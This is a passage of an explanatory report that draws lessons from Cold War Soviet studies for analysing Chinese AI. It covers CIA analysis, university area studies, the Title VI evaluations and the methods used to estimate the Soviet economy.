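# Building Expertise on Foreign AI: Lessons from Soviet Studies for Understanding China

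## What it takes to understand a rival's field, and how to judge success

Soviet studies, also called Sovietology, is the field that American universities and government agencies built after the Second World War to explain the Soviet Union. Over four decades the US government paid for a large part of it, through language courses, university centres, translation services and a growing staff of analysts. The Soviet Union censored its press, kept most foreigners out and hid much of its industry, and the US government had hardly anyone who could interpret the information that did get out. Chinese artificial intelligence now poses a related problem. Chinese companies publish far more than Soviet ministries did, but interpreting that material well takes many of the same skills.

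The US government began the Cold War with a severe shortage of experts on the Soviet Union. It employed about two dozen when Winston Churchill spoke of an Iron Curtain in March 1946, according to *The Cold War's Organization Man* (2009), an article in the magazine Humanities about the Columbia University scholar Philip Mosely. By 1948 the new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had 38 analysts in its Soviet and East European branch, of whom only 12 spoke any Russian. Kuhns (2022), a former CIA historian, adds that nine had lived in the Soviet Union, one had a doctorate and six had no degree at all. Many of the rest had studied subjects such as civil engineering or library science. Kuhns still considers 12 Russian speakers a high number for the time, because universities had few to offer either. The branch also covered Eastern Europe, so some of the other 26 analysts may have spoken Polish or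 Czech.

Training was only part of the trouble. The analysts had about an hour each morning to draft the president's daily summary, and roughly nine-tenths of its contents came from the State Department. Agents could not get into Stalin's police state, and the office could not cite intercepted signals in its publications. The CIA's *Introduction and Overview of the Conference Papers*, from a 2001 conference at Princeton on the agency's Soviet analysis, notes that the office relied mainly on unclassified material. Much of its work was therefore open-source intelligence: analysis for government drawn from material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as newspapers, journals and company reports. (The term has nothing to do with open-source software.)

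Universities responded with area studies, which teaches a region's language together with its history, politics, economy and society. Area studies centres, which grouped scholars by region instead of discipline, multiplied in the 1950s and 1960s. In government, the CIA abolished its first analytical office in 1950 and set up a board to produce National Intelligence Estimates. These are formal judgements agreed among the US intelligence agencies for senior officials, with any dissents noted. About 200 analysts worked on Soviet issues in the 1960s, and by the early 1980s the CIA's analytical directorate alone had some 800.

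### Four kinds of knowledge

An analyst of a foreign field needs to know the language, the technical subject and the institutions, and to have spent some time in the country. Reading Russian was never enough, because a gap in any of these areas leads to its own kind of mistake.

An analyst who can't read the language depends on the translator's choice of words. Chinese policy documents use the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a machine that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that the phrase means broadly capable AI and does not imply human equivalence. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, concludes that Beijing regards general intelligence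 as both attainable and necessary, and cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty. But Wu used the English letters "AGI" in a Chinese sentence, not the phrase in the policy documents, and an analyst working from translations would miss the difference.

An analyst who does not know the technical subject can misread good data. CIA analysts once thought they had tracked the launch of a Soviet antimissile rocket. After consulting Bell Telephone Laboratories, they realised they had watched a missile's tank break up as it skipped along the atmosphere. The story comes from the panel discussion printed with Clarence Smith's *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, a paper for the Princeton conference. On the same panel, the physicist Frank von Hippel described a more damaging case. University seismologists had evidence that the rock under the Soviet nuclear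 test site at Semipalatinsk carries shock waves differently from the rock in Nevada. According to von Hippel, the intelligence agencies refused to believe them, and the Reagan administration went on to falsely accuse Moscow of testing bombs above the 150-kiloton treaty limit.

An analyst who doesn't know a country's institutions gives its documents the wrong weight. For example, scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have drafted an AI law, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that the draft has no legal effect. The rules that do bind companies have mostly come as separate measures from regulators. An analyst can just as easily give law too little weight. In DigiChina's *Forum* on China's latest Five-Year Plan, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang disputes the common view that law hardly matters to Chinese technology,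 citing the prominence of regulation in the plan's chapter on emerging industries.

Without time in the country, an analyst mistakes what is visible from abroad for the whole. From Washington, Chinese AI can seem to be defined by a shortage of advanced chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the shortage was real but companies were adapting around it. Firms choose what to show at a trade conference, so a few days there provide limited evidence. Even long residence does not guarantee understanding. Mosely spent two years in Moscow in the early 1930s, scavenging for food through networks of friends, and still called the Soviet Union a "defender of peace" as the purges intensified.

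Hardly anyone has all four, so the CIA used teams to study weapons. Dozens of analysts worked on the Moscow antimissile system alone, according to Smith, and contractors who built similar American equipment tutored the agency's staff.

### Three tests of success

Three tests help show whether this kind of work succeeds. A description is accurate if it matches what later evidence, such as opened archives or satellite photographs, shows about conditions at the time. A forecast is sound if events go roughly as predicted, and for roughly the reasons given. Decision-makers have used the work if they read it and it informed what they did. Secretary of State George Marshall, for example, did not use the daily intelligence summary in this sense, because he stopped reading it after two weeks.

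Work can pass one test and fail another, as the CIA's 1977 study of Soviet oil did. The agency correctly identified the basic problems that would eventually bring production down. But it underestimated Soviet reserves, and it misjudged what would happen next because its analysts did not expect Moscow to pour workers and equipment into the Siberian fields in the middle of a five-year plan. The study also had readers in Moscow. The economist Vladimir Treml found references in the Communist Party's archives to two classified Soviet documents that cited CIA work on the oil industry, and the Kremlin shifted investment heavily towards oil and gas after the study came out. This does not prove that the study caused the shift, but if it did, the forecast was wrong partly because Soviet leaders acted on it.

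### Why credit is hard to assign

The CIA's first analytical office was right in its most important judgment, which it made before most of the investment in Soviet expertise. In March 1948 General Lucius Clay, the US military governor in Germany, cabled Washington that war with the Soviet Union might come "with dramatic suddenness". The army's leadership used the cable to argue for a bigger budget. CIA analysts rejected the idea that an attack was imminent, and a committee of the intelligence agencies told President Truman that it did not expect Soviet military action within 60 days. None occurred.

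Perhaps 12 Russian speakers were enough, or perhaps staying calm mattered more for this judgement than knowing Russian. The same office did much worse in Asia. In January 1950, five months before North Korea invaded the South, it called an invasion unlikely, and that autumn it repeatedly judged that China would stay out of the war. The influence of its correct judgements is also hard to measure. Kuhns thinks the assurances about Europe must have had a steadying effect, but also finds that on many issues the office's reports reinforced what policymakers already believed.

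Surveillance technology is a strong alternative explanation for later successes. In the mid-1950s the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to field 700 to 800 long-range bombers. Moscow never deployed more than 150, and the CIA was able to discredit the supposed "bomber gap" by 1958 largely because U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since July 1956. Satellite pictures discredited a similar "missile gap" in 1961. By September 1964 the Corona satellites had photographed all 25 of the Soviet Union's complexes for intercontinental missiles. Antennas near the Soviet border picked up telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test, which analysts used to work out its range and payload. Smith lists the sources behind these assessments as technical collection, human informants and, "occasionally", open publications, so language training deserves little of the credit.

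Smith's paper, written for a conference that the CIA co-sponsored, is a favourable account of the machines, but some of its details show their limits. From 1961 the agencies argued over a new missile, the SS-8. By early 1963 the same data were consistent with a warhead of either about 3,500 pounds or about 17,500. Expert panels persuaded most of the agencies to accept the smaller figure that year. The Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency held out until November 1964, when the Soviets paraded the missile through Moscow and anyone could see its size. A photograph of a launch site also can't show what the leadership intends to do with it, and people trained in Soviet politics had more to offer on that question.

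Other things also changed during the two decades in which universities were turning out specialists, so comparing estimates from before and after cannot separate the causes. Rae Huffstutler, a former head of the CIA's Soviet office, found the estimates of the 1970s far more detailed than those of the 1950s and credited better technical collection, more analysts and a stronger process for agreeing estimates. Huffstutler also credited Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who made military planners base their picture of the threat on National Intelligence Estimates. Comparing countries does not help either, because no similar government faced the same rival without making the investment. The best available method is to take particular pieces of work and ask what someone had to know to produce them.

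### Chinese AI in late 2026

A frontier lab trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), names seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, is not among the seven but belongs on any working list, and CNAS describes its new models alongside the others.

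Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance are large internet companies that can offer a chatbot to their existing customers. Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users over the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026. The rest are specialist AI companies. Zhipu began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, former engineers of the surveillance company SenseTime founded MiniMax in 2021, and DeepSeek became famous abroad when its R1 model surprised Western observers in January 2025. The model names that recur in the literature are Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot), GLM (Zhipu) and Doubao (ByteDance).

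Most Chinese labs release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs private. The Chinese labs also charge less. In January 2026, Luong reports, Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index at a quarter of the price, though newer models have since replaced both. Counting the releases requires care. The research group Epoch AI listed 337 Chinese open models for 2025, while China's State Council Information Office claimed 1,509 in July of that year. Luong warns that some tallies count every modified copy of an existing model as a new one.

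State and party bodies both make policy in China, but the party bodies hold the real political power. The table is based on Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide published after the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI.

| Body | Main role in AI policy |
|---|---|
| State Council | China's cabinet; issues the major development plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" initiative |
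| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main regulator; writes and enforces most binding rules on AI |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planner; coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads on AI+ |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Long-range science planning and research funding; serves as the office of the party's Central Science and Technology Commission |
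| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI, technical standards and testing |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International AI diplomacy |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls |
| Ministry of Public Security | Law enforcement side of regulation |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence service; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |

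These bodies often act together. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) carries the names of eight of them. One is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a party office that is the same body as the CAC, so a newcomer could easily count one regulator as two. New documents also appear quickly. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of official documents, lists a third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, dated September 2026, a few months after Sheehan's guide described the second.

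The division of labour between agencies also shifts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names the science ministry as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020. Since a reorganisation in 2023, the ministry has been less involved in domestic regulation and the NDRC has gained influence. Beijing never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and Sheehan could not confirm exactly how it works. One visible sign of the role is that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of the key regulations since mid-2023.

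## University Soviet studies and the refugee interviews

Russian studies barely existed in American universities before the Second World War. Samuel Harper, one of the field's biggest names between the wars, described its members as "freaks and nuts" and counted himself among them. David Engerman, a historian who has written a book on the field's rise and fall, repeated the line in ChinaTalk's *Lessons from Cold War Sovietology + DC Meetup*. He added that the few experts were scattered, sometimes quarrelsome, and as likely to work in journalism as at a university.

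The war produced the specialists who had been missing. The army and navy ran training programmes on dozens of campuses, including language courses for soldiers and sailors who might have to deal with Soviet forces. Historians and political scientists joined the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* (2010), a summary of a lecture by Engerman, the OSS grouped its researchers by region rather than subject, and universities did the same after the war. Columbia opened its Russian Institute in 1946 with OSS veterans as its core faculty, and Harvard's Russian Research Center followed in 1948.

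Private foundations paid for most of this at first. The Rockefeller Foundation supported Columbia and other graduate programmes, the Carnegie Corporation also gave large sums, and the Ford Foundation soon joined them. According to an opinion article in The Hill, the three gave "hundreds of millions of dollars" to area studies after the war, which would be billions at 2026 prices. That sum covers every region, so the Soviet share was smaller.

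A small circle decided how to spend the money, and Philip Mosely, the Columbia scholar who had lived in Moscow in the early 1930s, had a role in nearly every part of it. He chaired the Joint Committee on Slavic Studies, which gave out grants and divided teaching, training and research among the universities. Engerman, speaking to Inside Higher Ed, called the committee "the field's Politburo". Mosely also advised the Ford Foundation and later the federal Office of Education.

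Some of the early work was basic. American postal inspectors kept holding up copies of *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, and professors had to ask wartime friends in government to get them released. Scholars started the *Current Digest of the Soviet Press*, which translated and summarised articles and provided practically the only index to Soviet newspapers. They also obtained the Smolensk archive, Communist Party files that recorded how the party ran one region from day to day. The German army had captured the files in 1941, and American forces later took them from the Germans. According to Engerman's *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy*, research on the files showed how limited the Kremlin's reach was even inside the country.

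The early programmes made little use of Russian émigrés except as language teachers, because the professors in charge doubted that émigrés could be objective. When Berkeley hired the historian Nicholas Riasanovsky in 1955, the head of the department told him that he had voted against the appointment for that reason. But the field's best-known research project depended entirely on people who had left the Soviet Union.

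### The refugee interviews

In 1950 Harvard's centre began the Refugee Interview Project with money from the US Air Force. Its researchers wanted to study Soviet society with the latest methods from sociology, anthropology and social psychology. They could not get into the country, so they went to Germany, where many Soviet citizens had ended up during the war and then refused to go home. The team carried out more than 700 interviews and collected thousands of written questionnaires. The work also let young American scholars practise their Russian with people who had recently lived under Soviet rule.

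The sponsors disagreed about the project's purpose. One group in the Air Force, which later found support in Congress, wanted information from the refugees to help select bombing targets. The officers who managed the contract wanted first-rate sociology. Clyde Kluckhohn, the Harvard anthropologist, fought the targeting group, and the sociologists largely got their way. Engerman had expected to find a targeting study but changed his mind after reading the results.

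The researchers concluded that the Soviet Union was a stable industrial society. They found that most citizens supported their government, took pride in the country's industrial and military strength, and liked its welfare programmes. In their view, an invading American army should not expect these citizens to greet it as a liberator. These findings were unwelcome to the politicians and Air Force officers calling for the "rollback" of Soviet power in Eastern Europe.

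The refugees had refused to return to the Soviet Union, so they were not a representative sample of its population. The Harvard team's main safeguard was to compare groups within the sample, such as manual workers and professionals, instead of treating the overall percentages as a poll of Soviet opinion. A grudge shared by the whole sample would distort every group's answers, but the differences between groups may still be accurate.

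One would expect refugees to exaggerate how much people at home hated the regime, so their reports that the welfare system was popular were more convincing than the same reports from loyal citizens. But most of the refugees had left during the war, so their knowledge was already five to ten years old, and few could have known anything about decisions in the Kremlin. Engerman also thinks the results underplayed political repression, an error one would not expect from refugees.

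The study's description holds up fairly well on the question it was best placed to answer, which was whether ordinary people were about to revolt. They weren't, and the Soviet state lasted another four decades. The United States never invaded, so its prediction about an invasion remains untested.

It was a poorer guide to politics. The sociologist Daniel Bell and others warned in the 1950s that a picture of a stable, hierarchical society did not explain how its leaders would behave, but political scientists mostly ignored the warning. By 1966 Jerry Hough, a specialist in Soviet politics, worried that the field had replaced "a theory of politics" with a "theory of society".

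It is harder to show that decision-makers used the study. Engerman credits it, along with the Smolensk research, with weakening the assumption that an all-powerful party ruled over isolated people waiting for outside rescue. President Eisenhower's 1953 Solarium policy review turned away from directly challenging Soviet power in Eastern Europe. The timing fits Engerman's account, but it does not show that anyone at the White House had read the interviews, and the risk of war with a nuclear power was reason enough for caution. The project had a much clearer influence on other academics, shaping later studies of Soviet politics and encouraging the idea that industrial growth would gradually soften the regime.

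### Sputnik, Title VI and the exchanges

The federal government began regular funding only after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Congress responded the next year with the National Defense Education Act, which was mostly about science and mathematics but covered foreign languages in Title VI. The fullest account of Title VI's history and results is the National Research Council's *International Education and Foreign Languages* (2007), a review that Congress ordered.

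Title VI originally did four things:

- It paid up to half the cost of area studies centres at universities. The languages they taught had to be ones that American universities did not already teach adequately.
- It gave stipends to students of those languages, on the understanding that they would be available afterwards for university teaching or other public service.
- It funded research into teaching methods and new teaching materials.
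- It ran training institutes for schoolteachers, which Congress later moved out of Title VI.

Few people outside government took much interest in the language provisions. The National Academies committee's history of the law names only two outside groups that spoke up for them, the Modern Language Association and the American Council of Learned Societies. Congress authorised the programme for four years as an emergency measure. Representative William Dawson of Utah doubted that it would end on time, saying that "there is nothing so permanent as a temporary Government agency". Another member complained that nothing in the bill could make graduates go to Lebanon, or anywhere else, after learning the language. Congress later dropped even the loose expectation that graduates would teach or enter public service.

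The effect on universities was quick. Enrolments in foreign languages doubled between 1958 and 1962, Engerman told ChinaTalk. Russian and Spanish enrolments both doubled, so a general enthusiasm for languages probably explains part of the growth. Government research contracts had gone almost entirely to Harvard and Columbia, but the new money allowed Berkeley, Wisconsin, Indiana and Michigan to build large programmes too. Each university had to match its grant, so a federal dollar brought in roughly another dollar.

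The sums were small compared with defence spending. Title VI funding reached an early peak of about $15.8 million in the 1967 fiscal year, or roughly $155 million in 2026 dollars. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted about $229 million in total support from 1958 to the end of the 1978 fiscal year, which is around $2 billion in 2026 dollars if the spending was even across the period. That money paid for the study of every eligible region, not only the Soviet Union.

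| Fiscal year | Title VI funding, 2006 dollars | Approximate 2026 dollars | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | $95.4 million | $155 million | Three programmes |
| 2003 | $71.0 million | $115 million | The same three programmes only |
| 2006 | $91.5 million | $150 million | Nine programmes |

From 1973 onwards, Russia and Eastern Europe was one of the four regions where the programme supported the most centres, typically more than a dozen, alongside East Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, according to the National Academies' *Title VI and Fulbright-Hays Implementation*, a chapter of the same review. In 2006 the programme supported 124 centres across all regions, with an average grant of about $231,000 a year, or about $380,000 in 2026 dollars. That would pay for a few staff, and the universities covered most of the cost of running a centre.

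American students also needed to spend time in the Soviet Union. Mosely had proposed academic exchanges to the Soviet foreign ministry as early as 1943, and the Ford Foundation later helped to establish them. The International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX) ran them from 1968. The exchanges gave a generation of scholars direct experience of the country and, in some cases, access to sources they could not have seen otherwise. But students disliked how closely the American organisers supervised their personal lives, and they resented the State Department's involvement.

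### What the evaluations of Title VI found

Title VI was meant to produce people who could use foreign languages, but the Department of Education never reliably measured how well they learned them. It asked holders of Foreign Language and Area Studies (FLAS) fellowships, which Title VI funds for students, to rate their own speaking, reading and writing. Fellows gave both their "before" and "after" ratings when the fellowship ended, which makes it easy to exaggerate progress. In 2005 the department began asking whether they had also taken a standardised test, and 157 of 3,835 fellows said they had.

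The National Academies committee recommended that the department stop using these self-ratings. It also noted that few fellows were studying their language abroad. Between 2003 and 2005, 73 per cent studied only in the United States and 3 per cent spent a full year abroad, even though research had linked longer stays to larger gains. The department's rules discouraged travel. These findings cover fellows in all languages in the early 2000s, so they are only indirect evidence about students of Russian in the 1960s.

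The evidence on careers is better, although it also comes from long after the Cold War. The table gives the first known destinations of students from Title VI centres for Russian and East European studies between 2001 and 2003.

| Degree | Students traced | Federal government | US military | Higher education | Further study | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 1,852 | 74 (4%) | 40 (2%) | 64 (3%) | 398 (21%) | 773 (42%) |
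| Master's | 365 | 25 (7%) | 34 (9%) | 47 (13%) | 137 (38%) | 47 (13%) |
| Doctorate | 233 | 9 (4%) | 0 | 157 (67%) | 8 (3%) | 19 (8%) |

Critics used figures like these to argue that taxpayers were getting very little. In 2000, 2.3 per cent of graduates from centres for all regions went into the federal government and 0.9 per cent into the military. Martin Kramer, a historian of the Middle East, called the rate "astonishingly low" and suggested that at least 10 per cent would be reasonable. Steven Heydemann, a political scientist, used the same data to argue that the centres did train people for government and business.

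The overall percentage is misleading because a "graduate" of a centre was anyone who had taken 15 credit hours of its courses, so a chemistry student with five courses on Russia would count. Master's students are a better test, since many had chosen the subject to prepare for a job. In the table, 16 per cent of them went into federal or military service, which is well above Kramer's standard. Some may already have been in the military, because the Army sends officers to these centres for area training.

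Official counts probably missed people as well. The centres could not trace almost a thousand other Russian and East European students from those years. Some graduates with sensitive jobs would not report them, and the database listed graduates who worked for government contractors as private employees. Indiana University kept unusually good records and could name 111 graduates of its Russian and East European institute who had taken federal jobs over 15 years, or about seven a year. Its alumni included Robert Gates, who became director of the CIA, and James Collins, who became ambassador to Moscow.

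Government jobs were also hard to get. Living in a country of concern gave students useful experience, but it could also mean a long wait for a security clearance, which made them difficult to hire. The National Security Education Program, a separate Defense Department program, required students to look for government work in return for their grants. By 2006 it had placed more than 500 people in federal jobs, but in any given year about 350 were still looking.

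None of this shows what would have happened without Title VI. The National Academies committee had no comparison group of similar students from universities without a centre, and since Title VI paid for only part of each centre, it could not separate the effect of federal money from that of the university's other spending. The committee noted that the White House budget office had already rated the programmes "results not demonstrated" in 2004. That rating means nobody had collected the right evidence, not that the programmes had failed. The question was still unsettled in 2023, when members of Congress requested another study of graduates' jobs, the GAO's *Employment Information for Key Grant Programs that Foster Expertise in World Languages* (2023).

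The best evidence for Title VI is the range of languages that universities continued to teach. In the early 2000s its centres could teach 226 less common languages, compared with 75 at the government's two main language schools. When American agencies suddenly needed Central Asian languages after the attacks of September 2001, they used teaching materials that Title VI had been funding since the 1960s. Several of those languages were spoken in former Soviet republics, so part of the Cold War investment proved useful a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed.

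### Decline and repair

The field began to shrink while the Soviet Union was still at the height of its power. Around 1967 the Ford Foundation moved its money away from international studies at American universities, partly to build up universities overseas and to support urban and African-American studies at home. In a toast, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes imagined the foundation's president listing all the kinds of studies it supported and then asking whether Russian studies wasn't "a bit passé". Federal support then shrank too. The Nixon administration tried to abolish Title VI. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser and a former professor, helped to save it, but its funding fell sharply in the 1971 fiscal year and, adjusted for inflation, did not return to its 1967 level until 2002.

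The Vietnam War damaged the relationship between professors and officials. Mosely's generation had served in the Second World War and saw government work as a normal part of an academic job. They might advise a student one day and consult for the CIA the next, and it did not occur to most of them that this could affect their research. In the mid-1960s, a scandal over Project Camelot, a government-funded social science project, made these ties look much more suspect. In 1967, as protests spread across campuses, Mosely published an essay praising scholars for their influence on affairs of state. When he died in 1972, Secretary of State William Rogers praised him for having seen "no line between government and academic work", which many younger scholars would have considered a fault.

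Universities also stopped rewarding the work. Academic departments prefer to hire and promote people whose specialised research impresses other political scientists or economists. A young political scientist who spent years learning Russian and reading provincial newspapers could fall behind a colleague who built mathematical models. In the 1960s and 1970s, political scientists argued about "discipline vs. area", which one of them jokingly called "rigor vs. mortis". Engerman blames academics themselves for much of the decline.

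Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the Air Force had founded, studied the consequences for the government. In *Foreign language and international studies specialists*, Berryman, Langer and colleagues (1979) warned that inflation and lower funding were endangering library collections and research centres. One option they set out was for the government to smooth out supply and demand so that enough specialists would be available in a crisis. Four years later, in *Federal Support for Training Foreign Language and Area Specialists*, McDonnell, Stasz and Madison (1983) reported on the education and careers of FLAS fellows. They had no doubt that the fellows were talented and well trained, but universities were still training people in much the same way even though the job market had changed a great deal.

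Scholars and officials tried to repair their relationship by creating new institutions. In the 1970s a group of academics worked with the Pentagon, and eventually the CIA, to create the National Council for Soviet and East European Research. The government supplied the money, and scholars chose the recipients purely on academic merit. Recipients had to submit reports, which circulated in government agencies. The Kennan Institute, a Washington centre for research on the region, was also founded in the 1970s.

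In 1983 Congress passed the Soviet-Eastern European Research and Training Act, usually called Title VIII. It gave the field its own federal money for advanced research and training, and later paid for visiting scholars at the Kennan Institute, including Engerman. Training a specialist takes most of a decade, so the act came too late to produce new ones before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Engerman argues that the field had the ideas it needed to understand Gorbachev, but that its members were too busy quarrelling with one another.

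### Too close to government, or too far away

Engerman's main defence of Soviet studies is that it made American policy calmer. In the early 1950s, when public rhetoric was at its most warlike, specialists in the field were telling officials that the Soviet Union was stable and that its people did not want to be rescued. Engerman came to the subject through historians who distrusted government money in universities, so he had not set out to reach this conclusion. The refugee project is his best example, because the Air Force paid for it and many of its officers did not want the findings.

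Critics from the Vietnam generation believed that the money must have shaped the research. They had good reason to worry about secrecy, since some agencies had secretly sponsored scholarship and much of Mosely's and Kluckhohn's consulting was classified. The refugee project does not refute them, because it had sponsors who wanted real scholarship and were willing to resist colleagues who didn't. Engerman says that government agencies had narrowed their idea of "relevance" by the 1960s. He also thinks the circumstances of the early successes can't be repeated, because they depended on friendships and habits formed during the war.

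After September 2001, Kramer, Stanley Kurtz and Kenneth Whitehead, a former administrator of Title VI, made the opposite complaint. They argued that the programme had drifted away from national security, cared too little about language skills and, especially in Middle Eastern studies, supported scholars hostile to American foreign policy. In 2003 members of the House of Representatives proposed a permanent board to advise on the programme. The National Research Council's committee replied that universities are good at maintaining a broad supply of knowledge over decades, and that the government has its own schools for languages it needs immediately. The committee declined to rule on the charge of political bias, but observed that the left had made it as vigorously as the right.

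This second group has a fair point, given the weak data on language skills. But the most serious gap in Soviet studies was the lack of research on non-Russian nationalities, which had little to do with the distance between scholars and the government. The Soviet Union contained dozens of major nationalities, yet the great majority of American research was about Russia. Michael Karpovich, a Harvard historian who had grown up in the Caucasus, supervised eight dissertations on the other nationalities, and only one of them, by Pipes, became a published book. The languages were difficult, the regions were mostly closed to foreigners, and scholars generally assumed that only Moscow mattered. Many also believed, as Soviet officials did, that ethnic identity would fade as the country modernised.

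## Estimating the Soviet economy

For most of the Cold War, economics professors and CIA analysts used much the same methods to estimate how much the Soviet Union produced and how fast its output was growing. In the 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet economy would overtake their own. Max Millikan, the first head of the CIA's economic research office, wrote in 1951 that studying the Soviet economy "may well be the most important research job there is in the country". James Noren writes in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that about two-thirds of the office's economic and geographic analysts worked on the Soviet Union. Noren was a CIA economist, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

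The Soviet government published statistics, but analysts could not take them at face value. It reported industrial growth about two percentage points a year higher than the CIA's estimates. Its harvest figures counted grain as it came off the combine, including water, dirt and weed seeds. In the mid-1970s CIA analysts calculated that this overstated the crop by about 8 per cent on average. Their paper is one of several declassified documents in Noren's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance*.

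### Rebuilding the accounts

Abram Bergson and his colleagues at Columbia, Harvard and the RAND Corporation worked out how to build national accounts for the Soviet Union. National accounts record everything a country earns and spends in a year. Their total is gross national product (GNP), the value of all the goods and services the country produces. CIA analysts searched Soviet statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers for usable figures, and used Bergson's method of fitting Soviet institutions into American accounting rules. The CIA's *Construction of Soviet Gross National Product Accounts for 1950-55* (1955) was their first attempt to build these accounts in roubles.

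They started with what households earned in 1951. They had no published total for wages, so they worked forward from clues. The Soviet leader Vyacheslav Molotov had said that the wage bill in 1948 was almost double that of 1940, when it was 161 billion roubles. Another Soviet report put the 1948 figure 10 per cent above that of 1947. If the country had met its 1947 plan, the 1948 wage bill was 308 billion roubles, which fitted Molotov's remark. The workforce outside farming then grew by 15.3 per cent by 1951, and the analysts allowed another 5 per cent for rising pay:

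308 × 1.153 × 1.05 ≈ 373 billion roubles

Many other entries depended on ratios from before the war. Farm families ate much of what they grew, so the analysts estimated the quantities and valued the food at shop prices, minus the cost of processing, transport and distribution. That came to 143 billion roubles. They assumed that the income of independent craftsmen had the same ratio to the wage bill as in 1940, and admitted that the result was "a most tenuous measure". They then listed what households and the state spent, since income and spending have to match. Total GNP for 1951 came to 1,076 billion roubles, with a suggested margin of error of 5 to 10 per cent.

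Soviet prices caused more trouble. The state added a heavy sales tax, called the turnover tax, to food and consumer goods, so at shop prices consumption looked too large and defence too small. But the analysts could not remove the whole tax from their figures, because the state paid farmers so little for their crops that part of the tax covered the cost of land and farm machinery. They compared how much of the price of rye bread, beef and cotton cloth went to farmers in each country, and decided to keep about a third of the tax. This adjustment raised the estimate for defence from 10.5 to 12.9 per cent of output, and for investment from 21.8 to 27.6 per cent.

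Next they broke output down by sector. For most sectors they multiplied the number of workers by the average wage in the Soviet plan for 1941, then added an allowance for worn-out equipment. Industry made up 31.8 per cent of output, farming 29.4 per cent, and everything else 38.8 per cent.

These shares later served as weights for measuring growth. The CIA first tried to measure growth by correcting total spending for inflation, but it mostly failed to produce reliable price indexes. It turned instead to adding up the growth of each sector. Suppose that industry grows by 7 per cent in a year, farming by 2 per cent and everything else by 5 per cent. Each rate counts in proportion to the sector's share:

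(0.318 × 7) + (0.294 × 2) + (0.388 × 5) ≈ 4.8 per cent

The Soviet government published only parts of its input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A group led by Vladimir Treml, an economist at Duke University, partly reconstructed the tables for 1959, 1966, 1972, 1976 and 1982. The CIA used the group's work to improve the weights in its estimates and to correct Soviet prices that did not reflect costs.

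Sceptics object that elaborate calculations on poor data look more exact than they are. *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, makes this argument and recommends asking what motive each supplier of the data had to distort it. The 1955 accounts are open to this objection because one doubtful ratio often rested on another. But a constant percentage error does much less harm to estimates of growth than to estimates of size. If analysts overcount output by 20 per cent every year, their estimate of the economy's size is 20 per cent too high, but their growth rate is still right.

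### Converting roubles into dollars

To compare the Soviet and American economies, analysts had to know how many roubles bought as much as a dollar. They worked this out product by product. In 1951 a tonne of cement cost 185 roubles in the Soviet Union and $12 in the United States, or about 15 roubles to the dollar. A tonne of bricks cost 305 roubles, compared with $27 in the United States, or about 11 roubles to the dollar.

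The combined rate for cement and bricks depends on which country's output is priced. The Soviet Union made nearly equal tonnages of the two, and pricing that output in both currencies gives 12.6 roubles to the dollar. The United States made more than six times as much cement as brick, and pricing its output gives 14.2. The analysts did the same across the economy and settled on an average of 10.5 roubles to the dollar. At that rate, Soviet GNP in 1951 was $102.5 billion, or 31 per cent of American GNP.

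Estimates of the Soviet economy's size relative to America's can depend heavily on which country's prices are used. Countries tend to make more of what is relatively cheap for them to produce, so each economy looks larger at the other's prices. In a comparison for 1955, Soviet GNP was 26.8 per cent of American GNP at rouble prices and 53.4 per cent at dollar prices. The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product), which was 37.8 per cent in this case.

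Quality was harder to account for. The CIA bought Soviet goods and had American manufacturers of similar products appraise them, but it could not put a price on empty shelves or a lack of choice. In the 1951 comparison, the analysts measured services by the number of people working in them. They acknowledged that this treated unlike services as the same.

### How a fall in productivity appears

Output can grow because a country uses more workers and machines, or because it uses them better. Economists call the second source total factor productivity. They cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from total growth. In the formula the CIA generally used, 1 per cent more labour might add 0.75 per cent to output, and 1 per cent more capital might add 0.25 per cent.

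The figures in this example are illustrative, though the growth rates are close to the CIA's estimates for the late 1950s and early 1960s.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 6.5% | 4.5% |
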